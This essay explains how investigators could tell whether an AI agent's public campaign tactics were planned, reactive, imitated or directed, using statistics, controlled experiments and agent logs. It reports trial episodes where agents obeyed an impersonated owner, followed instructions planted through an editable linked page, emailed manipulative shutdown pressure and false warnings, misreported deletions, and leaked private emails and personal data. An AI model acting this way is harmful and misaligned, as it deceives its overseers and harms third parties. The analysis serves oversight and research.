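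Schroeder and colleagues also propose stronger proof of where posts come from, including ways for people to verify themselves while staying anonymous. This would do little about Rathbun's posts, because readers already knew that an agent had published them, though it might help hold an operator accountable. The researchers also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international institutions that would collect evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. If the observatory also collected cases in which an agent accepted a refusal and moved on, researchers could start to estimate how common campaigns are.

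Schroeder and colleagues raise many of the objections themselves. Real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, and attackers could train swarms to imitate these movements. Governments could use monitoring rules to punish platforms selectively. Many people have no identity documents, and a real-name policy would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Swarms could file false reports to get their opponents labelled. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for handling false positives.

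They also recognise that AI can help with legitimate advocacy. If people disclose their use of it and don't impersonate anyone, it could let those who lack time or fluency in the language take part in public debate. An agent that openly campaigns for a new cycle lane on behalf of a busy parent may change its arguments after each refusal, as any good campaigner would.

The privacy objection is stronger for sequences than for single posts, because detecting a sequence requires keeping and labelling a history of what someone argued and how they felt. A patient might accuse a hospital of neglect, apologise for swearing at the staff and then describe how much the experience hurt. The bird-map campaign followed the same order, so a system that scanned everyone for that pattern would also build files on people at some of the worst moments of their lives.

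A site could reduce this risk by assembling a history only after a complaint, and only from public posts about the dispute. It could also monitor only accounts that say they are agents. This limit would protect most people, but it would miss covert agents and give operators a reason not to disclose their agents.

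## Testing whether the order of tactics is more than chance

Any set of posts has to appear in some order, so a run from accusation to apology to plea can look deliberate even if it arose by chance. Before asking why an agent used a certain order, an investigator should check whether chance could easily have produced it. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the effort goes into preparing the posts so that the result is meaningful.

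### Choosing the posts

The investigator first needs a rule for which posts belong to the campaign, since there are 14,950 ways to choose four posts from the 26 on Rathbun's blog alone. In the bird-map case, the rule might include every public post by the account that mentions the map or the editors, from the deletion until two weeks pass without another such post. Someone who won't label the posts should apply the rule.

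The investigator next decides how much text each label covers. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen (2017) call this "unitizing" in *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings*. Researchers who study workplace meetings might label a speaker's whole turn, or divide it because the speaker suggests an idea and then gives a reason for it. A post can also mix tactics, as Rathbun's first one did. The simplest way to test order across posts is to give each post one label for its main tactic. Labellers can also note a second tactic, and the investigator can rerun the test with that one to see whether the result changes.

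### Labelling without knowing the order

Labellers should receive the posts in random order, without dates, and shouldn't know which order of tactics the investigator expects. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* explains that expectations affect what people record. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* cites a finding that two-thirds of the recording errors in several psychology studies favoured the observer's hypothesis. A labeller who knows that the bird-map agent's "there seems to be no place for it" came last may read it as a plea, but might have called it an accusation if it had come first.

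Labellers can sometimes infer a post's place in the sequence from its text. A labeller who reads "I was too sharp this morning" can tell that a harsher post came earlier, and deleting the sentence would remove part of the apology. Researchers can check for this problem by asking labellers to guess the order once they have finished. If they do much better than chance, they weren't really blind to the order.

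### Measuring agreement

At least two people should label every post independently. The percentage of labels on which they agree can be misleading when a tactic is rare, because they will agree on most posts just by leaving them unlabelled. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people each label 10 of 100 posts as apologies, but only 5 posts get that label from both. They agree on 90 posts (5 apologies and 85 others). If each had picked 10 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of the posts (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

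In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge whether discussions on Moltbook contained a real attempt to resolve a criticism. The models agreed 99.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.77 because both nearly always answered no.

With more than two labellers, or with some labels missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha instead. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) reports an alpha of 0.76 for two people labelling propaganda techniques, just below the 0.8 that it cites as high agreement. An overall figure can hide low agreement on particular techniques. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, two experts labelled 53 AI replies and discussed their disagreements. Kappa was 0.847 with all decisions pooled but 0.597 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that they agreed less about the rarer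 ones. Researchers testing the order of tactics should therefore report agreement separately for accusations, apologies and pleas.

A language model can label far more posts than people can, but its labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even with the best models, labelling errors led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses tested. By choosing among models and rewordings of the prompt, they could also produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of hypotheses where no effect existed. An investigator should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing any results. Using a small set of human labels instead may be better still, since Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone often gave the best protection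 against false positives.

A model's answers can also vary between runs. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three models scored the same code changes twice, and each model's two scores agreed between 88.5% and 92.4% of the time.

### Comparing the order with shuffled orders

A permutation test compares the actual order of the posts with every order they could have had. The p-value is the share of those orders that fit the prediction at least as well as the actual one. The test evaluates the assumption that every order was equally likely, which statisticians call exchangeability. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the researcher must choose the measure of fit before seeing the data, and the p-value can never be below 1/n! for n items.

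Three posts have only six possible orders, so a prediction of the full order has a 1 in 6 chance (16.7%) of being right by luck. The original bird-map campaign is therefore too short to pass the usual 5% threshold. Suppose the agent adds a fourth post on Wednesday that cites an ornithologist who uses its map. Four different tactics have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. If the investigator had predicted accusation, apology, plea and appeal to authority in that order, the chance of being right by luck would be 1 in 24, or 4.2%.

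A vaguer prediction is much weaker evidence when it comes true. For example, the attack comes before the plea in half of all possible orders. A near miss is also weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 orders (16.7%) either match the full prediction or differ from it only by swapping two neighbouring posts. If two of the four posts were accusations, there would be only 12 distinguishable orders, and a full prediction would have an 8.3% chance of being right by luck.

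Neither 1 in 24 nor 1 in 2 applies if the investigator makes the "prediction" after reading the posts, because a description of whatever order occurred is certain to fit. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* calls this kind of reasoning circular, because it tests a hypothesis on the data that suggested it. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* points out that people can do this without meaning to. The usual safeguard is to register a public, time-stamped plan before looking at the data. The sequence that people noticed in Rathbun's posts can serve as a prediction for the next case, but those same posts can't confirm it.

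Long campaigns have too many orders to list, since ten posts with different tactics have more than 3.6 million. A computer can sample them instead. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) gives a formula that remains valid with a sample:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that fit at least as well) / (1 + number of shuffles)

One could measure fit by counting the pairs of posts that are in the predicted order. If 19 of 999 shuffles have at least as many such pairs as the real campaign, then, counting the real order, p is 20/1,000, or 2%.

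Treating all orders as equally likely is questionable, because an apology for an accusation can't sensibly come before the accusation. If the investigator allows only the 12 orders in which the accusation comes before the apology, the perfect prediction for the bird-map agent has an 8.3% chance of occurring by luck, instead of 4.2%. The investigator should decide which orders are possible before running the test, because the choice can change the test's conclusion.

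### Combining several campaigns

A weak prediction becomes more informative if it holds repeatedly. If both orders were equally likely, the attack would come before the plea in all of five independent campaigns 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵, or 1 in 32). It would come first in at least four of the five 18.8% of the time, so a single exception makes the result much weaker evidence. Ten campaigns allow for one exception, because the attack would come first in nine or more only 1.1% of the time.

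The campaigns must be independent, and the investigator must find them in a way that doesn't depend on the order of their tactics. News reports are a poor source because an agent that opens with an attack is more likely to attract a journalist. Tom had written about Rathbun before its own dispute, so even those two cases aren't fully independent. Five agents with the same model and persona file may behave more like one agent observed five times. Zhang and colleagues compared five pairs of communities and faced the same limit of 1 in 32. They note that they could have got a smaller figure only by treating comments from the same threads and authors as independent.

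If there are many posts, an investigator can also use lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one kind of behaviour follows another more often than its overall frequency would predict. For example, apologies might make up 10% of an agent's posts but 40% of the posts right after an accusation. *A Mixed Methods Framework for Psychoanalytic Group Therapy* gives a minimum of 30 coded items for this method, so four posts are too few.

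### What label errors do to the test

These calculations assume that the labels are correct. If a labeller is right about each post 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all four labels will be right in only 41% of campaigns (0.8⁴), so the labels would match the predicted order in only 41% of campaigns even if every agent followed it exactly. The prediction about attack and plea depends on only two labels, which will both be right 64% of the time. To get all four right in 90% of campaigns, the labeller would need to be about 97.4% accurate on each post.

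If labellers don't know where each post came in the campaign, their errors mostly hide real patterns. They are as likely to misread a post in one position as in another, so shuffling the labels still shows how often an order would arise by chance. Errors that depend on position are worse because they can create an order that wasn't there. A labeller with 80% accuracy who hasn't seen the dates may therefore be less likely to produce a false pattern than a more accurate one who has.

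### False alarms across a whole site

A test that works for one suspicious account can produce mostly false alarms if a site applies it to everyone. Suppose 100 of a site's 100,000 accounts are running campaigns, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 campaign accounts and 999 innocent ones, so only 8.3% of its flags will be right.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through the same figures for deepfake fraud and show that the share of correct flags depends heavily on how common attacks are. With the same detector, 47.6% of flags are correct if 1% of cases are attacks, but only 0.9% are correct if attacks make up 0.01% of cases. Reducing the rate of wrongful flags is just as important. With attacks at the original 0.1%, 47.4% of flags are correct if the detector wrongly flags one innocent case in 1,000.

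The permutation test would do even worse as a detector. If each of the 99,900 innocent accounts had four posts with four different tactics in random order, about 4,160 of them would match a fully specified order by chance. Passing a 4.2% threshold is therefore moderate evidence against an account that someone had a separate reason to examine, but almost no evidence against one found by searching the whole site.

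*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces discussion of this problem in computer security to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and says that people still underestimate it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured it on hijacked agents. One detector had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of runs were attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Some detectors also flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones. For a campaign detector, the difficult harmless cases would be people in real disputes.

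Nobody knows how common agent campaigns are. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) notes that even platforms don't know what share of their accounts are ordinary fakes. Zhang and colleagues provide one hint that campaigns could be rare. On Moltbook, authors whose comments were challenged returned to the discussion only 1.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% on Reddit. But an agent could ignore the thread and complain on its own blog instead. Checking only accounts that someone has complained about should help, because campaigns are probably more common among them.

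### Why a non-random order is not a plan

Even if the labels are good and the prediction was made in advance, an order that clearly beats chance only rules out random ordering. Planning, reaction, imitation or the operator's instructions could still explain the order.

Ordinary arguments have an order too. *SAD* (2026) divided argumentative dialogues into a beginning, middle and end, found different strategies in each, and concluded that participants don't use them randomly. Such an order can arise without anyone planning the whole dialogue, since people have to introduce a subject before they can sum it up.

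Training can also give a model a habitual order. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a small model trained with rewards to persuade. About 80% of its first turns contained open questions about the other party's concerns, and its concrete plans and requests for a decision peaked in the middle turns. An observer could predict this order very well, but the model may only have learned which move tends to succeed at each point, without working out a sequence in any particular conversation. Such a habit is close to imitation, although it comes from rewards as well as from human writing.

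Earlier text can influence later text even more directly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that when small models had just made a failed tool call, seeing that call in their record made them more likely to write it again. The error message contributed little to this effect. An agent that reads its own accusation before each new post might likewise repeat it, producing a run of accusations that a random shuffle would be unlikely to match.

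Finding no pattern in the order of tactics also proves little. *DOMIC* (2026), a statistics paper, shows that no test can certify from a single series that its order is random. An agent might also plan a different order for each audience, which would make its tactics look shuffled across many campaigns.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Public records are also a poor guide to what caused a change of tactic. Zhang and colleagues compared Reddit users' comments before and after someone first challenged them, and found that the users hedged more afterwards. But when the researchers repeated the comparison around an earlier date on which nothing had happened, the average shift was even larger. The users had already been changing, so the challenge probably didn't cause much of the shift.

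An experiment avoids this by assigning the response at random. Researchers could set up a private copy of a forum and give an agent a goal, such as getting a map accepted. After its first post, they would save the agent's files and conversation and start many copies from that point. Each copy would get silence, criticism or acceptance in response to the post. The operator would also send each copy either no message, a neutral "any updates?", or "act more professionally". The forum would then stay silent, so that researchers could trace differences in the later posts to the forum's response and the operator's message.

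*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar method to find the causes of agents' failures. Its software restores a run to a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action as a placebo, because a model can behave differently the second time even when nothing has changed. The campaign experiment would need several copies in each condition for the same reason.

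The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | After silence or criticism | After acceptance | Effect of the operator's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Much the same order after either | The campaign stops, because the agent has what it wanted | Small, unless the agent revises its plan |
| Reactive | Apologies mainly after criticism | Thanks, or no further posts | Small, unless the agent treats the message as criticism |
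| Imitated | Apology and plea may follow either | A plea may still appear | Small |
| Directed | Little difference between the two | Tactics still follow the message | Large |

Zhang and colleagues have already run part of this experiment. They gave GPT-5.4 a claim to defend and varied what it was shown of another user's reply. The model used words of concession or clarification, such as "fair point", in 40.9% of its answers when shown a challenge, compared with 7.3% when shown a neutral comment of the same length and 7.8% when shown no text. This is good evidence that criticism can trigger something like an apology. But the model wrote only one answer each time, so the result doesn't show what it would have posted next.

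Running ten different disputes ten times in each of the nine conditions would give 900 runs, with 300 for each type of response. This is better than running one dispute 900 times, because those results might apply only to its opening post. If apologies rose from 10% after silence to 20% after criticism, the difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error. That is unlikely to be chance, although similarities between runs of the same dispute would weaken the evidence somewhat. The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, and the labellers shouldn't know which response an agent received.

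An agent that planned to apologise only if the editors objected would still appear to be reacting spontaneously. To tell the two apart, the researchers could delete the agent's notes and earlier conversation after the first post in half of the runs, while leaving the post and any reply on the forum. The agent should then stop apologising if it was relying on a stored plan, but not if it was reacting to criticism. Continued apologies would not rule out planning, though, because the agent might have read the thread and made the same plan again.

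## What agent logs show that public posts cannot

Rerunning an agent under different conditions is the best way to find out why it changed tactics, but few investigators will get the chance once an agent has caused trouble. The next best thing is its log, which can show what the agent read before each post, who sent it instructions and what it had already scheduled.

### What each part of a log can show

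The system prompt is the text a model receives before any conversation. If it contains "complain first and apologise later", the operator chose that sequence. If it sets only a goal, the operator could still have specified the sequence in later messages. As with Rathbun, a combative persona may help explain an attack but not what the agent does next.

Operator messages are most useful for their timing. If an operator sends "Now apologise" ten minutes before the agent posts an apology, that is strong evidence that the operator directed the sequence. If a complete log contains no operator message between two posts, nobody prompted the second post at the time, though an earlier instruction might still cover it.

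The log also has to identify the sender reliably. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In their existing channel, Ash detected the impersonation because the researcher's account ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name and followed instructions to delete its memory and persona files. If the log recorded only display names, those instructions would appear to come from the owner.

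Dated versions of the persona and memory files can show when a plan first appeared and who wrote it. For Rathbun, they might have shown who added "Don't stand down". A plan saved before the first post is evidence that the posts were planned, but an agent may announce a plan and never save it. In the same trial, an agent called Mira said that it had learned its lesson and would stop carrying out a researcher's file requests, but Shapira and colleagues found no such policy in its memory files.

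A saved file can also be misleading if it links to an outside page. One researcher persuaded Ash to store a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added instructions to it disguised as holidays. Ash followed them about half the time, and on one "holiday" it sent another agent manipulative emails to try to make that agent shut down. Because the instructions changed while the link in Ash's memory stayed the same, a log needs a copy of each outside page as it was when the agent read it.

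A scheduled job is good evidence of planning if it names a tactic and predates the feedback. A job that only tells the agent to check the forum fits a reactive sequence equally well. The investigator should find out who created the job, because the agents in the trial rarely scheduled anything unless their owners told them to. The investigator should also check what started each run, because people sometimes restarted failed jobs or triggered a check by hand.

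The log can include research that the agent never posted. If it showed that Rathbun looked up Shambaugh's history before Shambaugh closed the pull request, that would suggest preparation, whereas a later search could also be a reaction to the closure. A search for how the maintainers had treated earlier apologies would suggest that Rathbun chose to apologise in order to influence them.

Discarded drafts can help in a similar way. If the bird-map agent wrote its plea on Monday morning and held it back until Tuesday, the order probably wasn't a reaction to Monday's replies. But an agent doesn't always choose to abandon a draft. Quinn, an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, had gathered its material on the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai when its reply broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the model's provider. People in the channel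 might have thought Quinn had dropped the subject.

The record of feedback the agent read is the best evidence for or against a reactive sequence. It could show, for example, whether Gemini opened the helpdesk's reply before publishing its plea for help.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to support from a log, because the log doesn't show which training examples influenced the model. An investigator can usually support it only by ruling out plans, instructions and feedback as explanations for a post. An exception is when the agent has recently read about someone else's quarrel, as Tom had when it wrote about Rathbun.

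### Two logs behind the same posts

The log excerpts below are invented. In both versions, the bird-map agent publishes the same complaint and the same apology at the same times on Monday.

| Time | Planned version | Reactive version |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | Reads a notice that the editors have deleted the map | Reads the same notice |
| 08:57 | Reasoning: "Complain now. Apologise tonight, so I look fair when I ask for help tomorrow." | Reasoning: "They gave no reason. Someone on the forum may know the rules." |
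| 08:58 | Creates a job for 18:00: "Post the apology" | Creates no job |
| 09:00 | Posts the complaint | Posts the complaint |
| 18:00 | The job starts; the agent doesn't open the thread | A routine check starts; the agent opens the thread and reads a reply calling its post unfair to volunteers |
| 18:02 | Reasoning: "Keep it short and take the blame." | Reasoning: "That's a fair point. I was rude." |
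| 18:03 | Posts the apology | Posts the apology |

The agent's reasoning makes the difference obvious, but an investigator could also tell the two versions apart from its logged actions. In the planned version, the agent scheduled the apology nine hours ahead and read no replies before posting it. In the reactive version, it had not scheduled an apology and read a rebuke three minutes before apologising.

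The reactive version doesn't rule out imitation, because the model might have apologised that evening even without the rebuke. It also doesn't explain Tuesday's plea, whereas in the planned version the agent already meant to ask for help the next day.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what actually drives the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* treats the question as one of tracing a path:

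P → C → A

When a model's written reasoning is faithful, the information that determines its answer passes through that reasoning. When it is unfaithful, some of that information goes straight from the prompt to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two requirements. The reasoning must contain enough information to produce the answer, and the model must actually use it. A passage can meet the first requirement and still be a rationalisation, so a convincing explanation for an apology isn't enough to show why the agent apologised.

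The evidence on whether models meet these requirements is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models frequently used hints in the prompt without mentioning them in their reasoning. An agent might likewise apologise because of an operator's message but write down a different reason. Reasoning that omits the operator is therefore weak evidence that the operator had no influence.

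The same summary cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's careful comparison of an apology with another attack could likewise have been written after the agent had already chosen between them. However, Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx (2025) note that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

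That last finding is a reason to trust some parts of a log more than others. A model can probably write a hurt-sounding post without any written reasoning, so its stated motive for the tone deserves little weight. A plan lasting several days deserves more, because an OpenClaw agent that follows one has to reread it in each new session. Investigators can also compare a dated plan with what the agent did next, though the persuaders in *Belief Cascades* often failed to put everything they planned into their posts.

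*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a more direct test, in which the researcher changes the factor that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For the reactive bird-map log, the researcher would restart the agent at 18:00 without the rebuke. If the agent apologised in nine of ten runs with the rebuke and eight of ten without it, the rebuke would explain very little, even if the agent had given it as the reason.

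These results may not fully apply to agents in public disputes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which faithfulness depended on the combination of model, task and reasoning. It also cites a finding that internal drafts may be more faithful than visible outputs. If that holds for agents, Rathbun's private reasoning would be better evidence of its intentions than "Two Hours of War", which it wrote for readers. But the reasoning may no longer exist, and OpenClaw lets the owner set how much of it the model produces.

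### What full records showed in a laboratory

Shapira and colleagues published Discord conversations and agent session records from their trial. One episode resembles a public sequence of apologies. Ash had posted a document naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, objected in a public Discord channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove Alex's name, but Alex dismissed the offer and kept demanding more.

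Ash then deleted the researchers' names from its memory files and offered to show what it had removed. It also offered to delete the whole memory file, but withdrew that offer. Finally, it agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it.

Ash's concessions followed new demands from Alex, so they look much more like reactions than a planned bid for sympathy. Someone who saw only Ash's messages might suspect such a bid, because the sacrifices kept growing. After more than an hour of this, Ash's owner told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash immediately agreed to stay, which would probably not have happened so easily if its contrition had been planned.

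The records also help investigators check an agent's claims. Ash told Alex that "the record is gone", but the names were still in the conversation the model was reading. In another case, Ash said it had deleted a secret email, but its owner then found it in the mailbox. Investigators should compare an agent's statements with the files and tool results instead of treating the log as one consistent account.

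Later that month, Ash ran something closer to an accusation campaign after a researcher impersonated its owner, invented an emergency and asked it to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed a warning about a dangerous person to its full mailing list and others, and tried to publish it on Moltbook. The index to the published logs lists at least 52 agents contacted. Recipients could easily have thought that Ash had started the campaign itself.

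This case shows why an operator's denial is not enough to establish that an agent acted on its own. Ash's real owner could truthfully have denied ordering the campaign, even though someone else had directed it. The same could be true of Rathbun, whose operator denies ordering the attack.

Even an owner who is watching can get this wrong. During the trial, agents kept replying to one another, and their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going.

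Full records can therefore distinguish reaction from direction in cases where someone reading only the posts would be misled. They don't show how common either is, because the researchers were deliberately trying to make the agents fail. None of the published case studies follows an agent running its own public campaign over several days.

### Searching long logs

A person can read the bird-map log in a minute, but real logs are far longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts from the institute's tests, each dozens of pages long. Researchers increasingly use language models to search them.

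*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool from the research organisation Transluce. It helps users find broken tasks, faults in the software around a model and unexpected behaviour. According to its documentation, Transluce now also lets users turn a vague category such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure. A model then applies the procedure to many runs to estimate how common the behaviour is.

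A Docent analysis can combine structured queries with reading steps. The queries filter and count records, and give the same result every time. In the reading steps, a language model evaluates the text that a query returns, as Transluce explains. This combination would suit the study of sequences. If the log stores the relevant events in a searchable form, a query could find every post that followed a refusal and list what the agent had opened in between. A model would then label the tactics, and another query would count the apologies that came after the agent had read criticism. The model might mislabel some tactics, but this would not change the recorded times.

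Other tools do related work. The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives steps for using the institute's open-source program. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discusses using AI to find agents that cheat on tests. Cheating may be visible in a single action, but detecting a sequence of tactics requires examining several actions together.

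Some evidence suggests that behaviour spread over many steps is harder to assess. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding from HAICosystem, a simulation of agents and users, that single-turn tests can substantially underestimate risk. They also describe OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents more than 350 multi-turn tasks. It combines fixed checks of the final result with a model that judges the whole run, but such judges can be unreliable on nuanced failures. Log searches can also produce mostly false leads, as the detector of hijacked agents did, so they are better for choosing which logs to read than for deciding why an agent acted.

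### Who holds the logs

The operator usually has the fullest record but may delete or alter it. Rathbun's private logs are missing. Some operators never make a record at all. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did*, a guide to one company's agent software, describes a setting that keeps the structure of a conversation without its content and another that records no transcript.

The model provider may also hold a copy of part of the log. For an OpenClaw agent, that part includes the conversation and the persona and instruction files. But a provider sees only what is sent to its own models, so if an operator switches between providers, as Rathbun's did, each one holds only part of the record. If an operator runs a downloaded model on their own machine, there may be no provider record.

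OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, shows how much a provider can still learn. It covers two groups, one from Russia and one from Iran, that used ChatGPT for covert influence operations. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the findings provide information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

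The Russian group controlled the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through it. Many contained original research by local staff who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The articles would therefore have been a poor guide to who controlled the centre.

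The ChatGPT accounts revealed much more. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably ran the centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior.

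Those reports also connected events that looked separate in public. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. They also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press. OpenAI found matching stories, some quoting a Polish member of the European Parliament.

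If the claims are true, the group first staged the school events and then stirred up anger about them. This order looks planned, since the events would have served little purpose without the publicity. But the reports described the steps afterwards, so they are weaker evidence of a plan than a note written beforehand. OpenAI also cautions that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

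The Iranian records linked different authors rather than different events. Readers saw seven journalists who together published almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that one operation used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches to editors for all seven. OpenAI still couldn't identify the people or organisation responsible.

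Both cases involved people using a chatbot, so they aren't evidence about how autonomous agents order their tactics. They also show that a provider may see only part of a campaign. In most instances, OpenAI didn't see the Russian group using its models to create campaign content. Lautman also mentions invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network that may be linked to the group, had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

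OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a Chinese operation whose records were similarly split. According to CNN, one operative kept a journal of the network's work in ChatGPT, while other tools generated much of the network's content. OpenAI had to match the journal with what had appeared online, including false rumours that a Chinese dissident had died. An investigator reconstructing the order of an agent's tactics may likewise need the provider's records, the operator's files and the public posts.

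### Identifying agents and keeping their logs

Shapira and colleagues review several proposals that would make this easier. Kolt proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and logging. Shavit and colleagues recommend recording both reasoning and actions, and giving each agent an identifier that leads to a responsible person. Chan and colleagues want shared technical systems that tie actions to an agent or a person and support incident reports. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative that prioritises agent identity and authorisation.

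An identifier could connect an agent's posts on different sites, such as Tom's on Wikipedia, Moltbook and its own blog, and help an investigator find out whom to ask for the log. It wouldn't show who chose the tactics. In the case of Ash's mass emails, it would lead to an owner who knew nothing about the order to send them.

Keeping logs helps only if they last until someone asks for them. Rathbun's operator came forward about six days after the attack, and many disputes will take longer to attract attention. Operators could keep logs for a short period by default and for longer after a complaint. They could also give an outside body a daily cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it also couldn't be used to recover a deleted log.

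Agent logs pose a high privacy risk because they contain much more than the agent's posts. In the trial, an agent named Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most unrelated to that person. Another agent, Jarvis, passed on an email containing an invented owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details. A complete log of an agent that handles someone's email would store the same kind of information, including messages from people who never agreed to have them logged.

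A company that stores such records may also use them for other purposes. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts could contain sensitive personal information. Identifiers could endanger dissidents, as a real-name policy would. An independent registrar could keep the owner's name private unless someone made a serious complaint, though a government might force the registrar to reveal it.

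A smaller log would reduce these problems. It could leave out the text and record only when the agent created a job, opened a page, received a message or published a post, with a code for each sender. This would distinguish the two bird-map logs, because in one the agent created a job at 08:58 and opened nothing before the evening post. It would not show a plan that existed only in the agent's reasoning, so an investigator would sometimes still need the full text.
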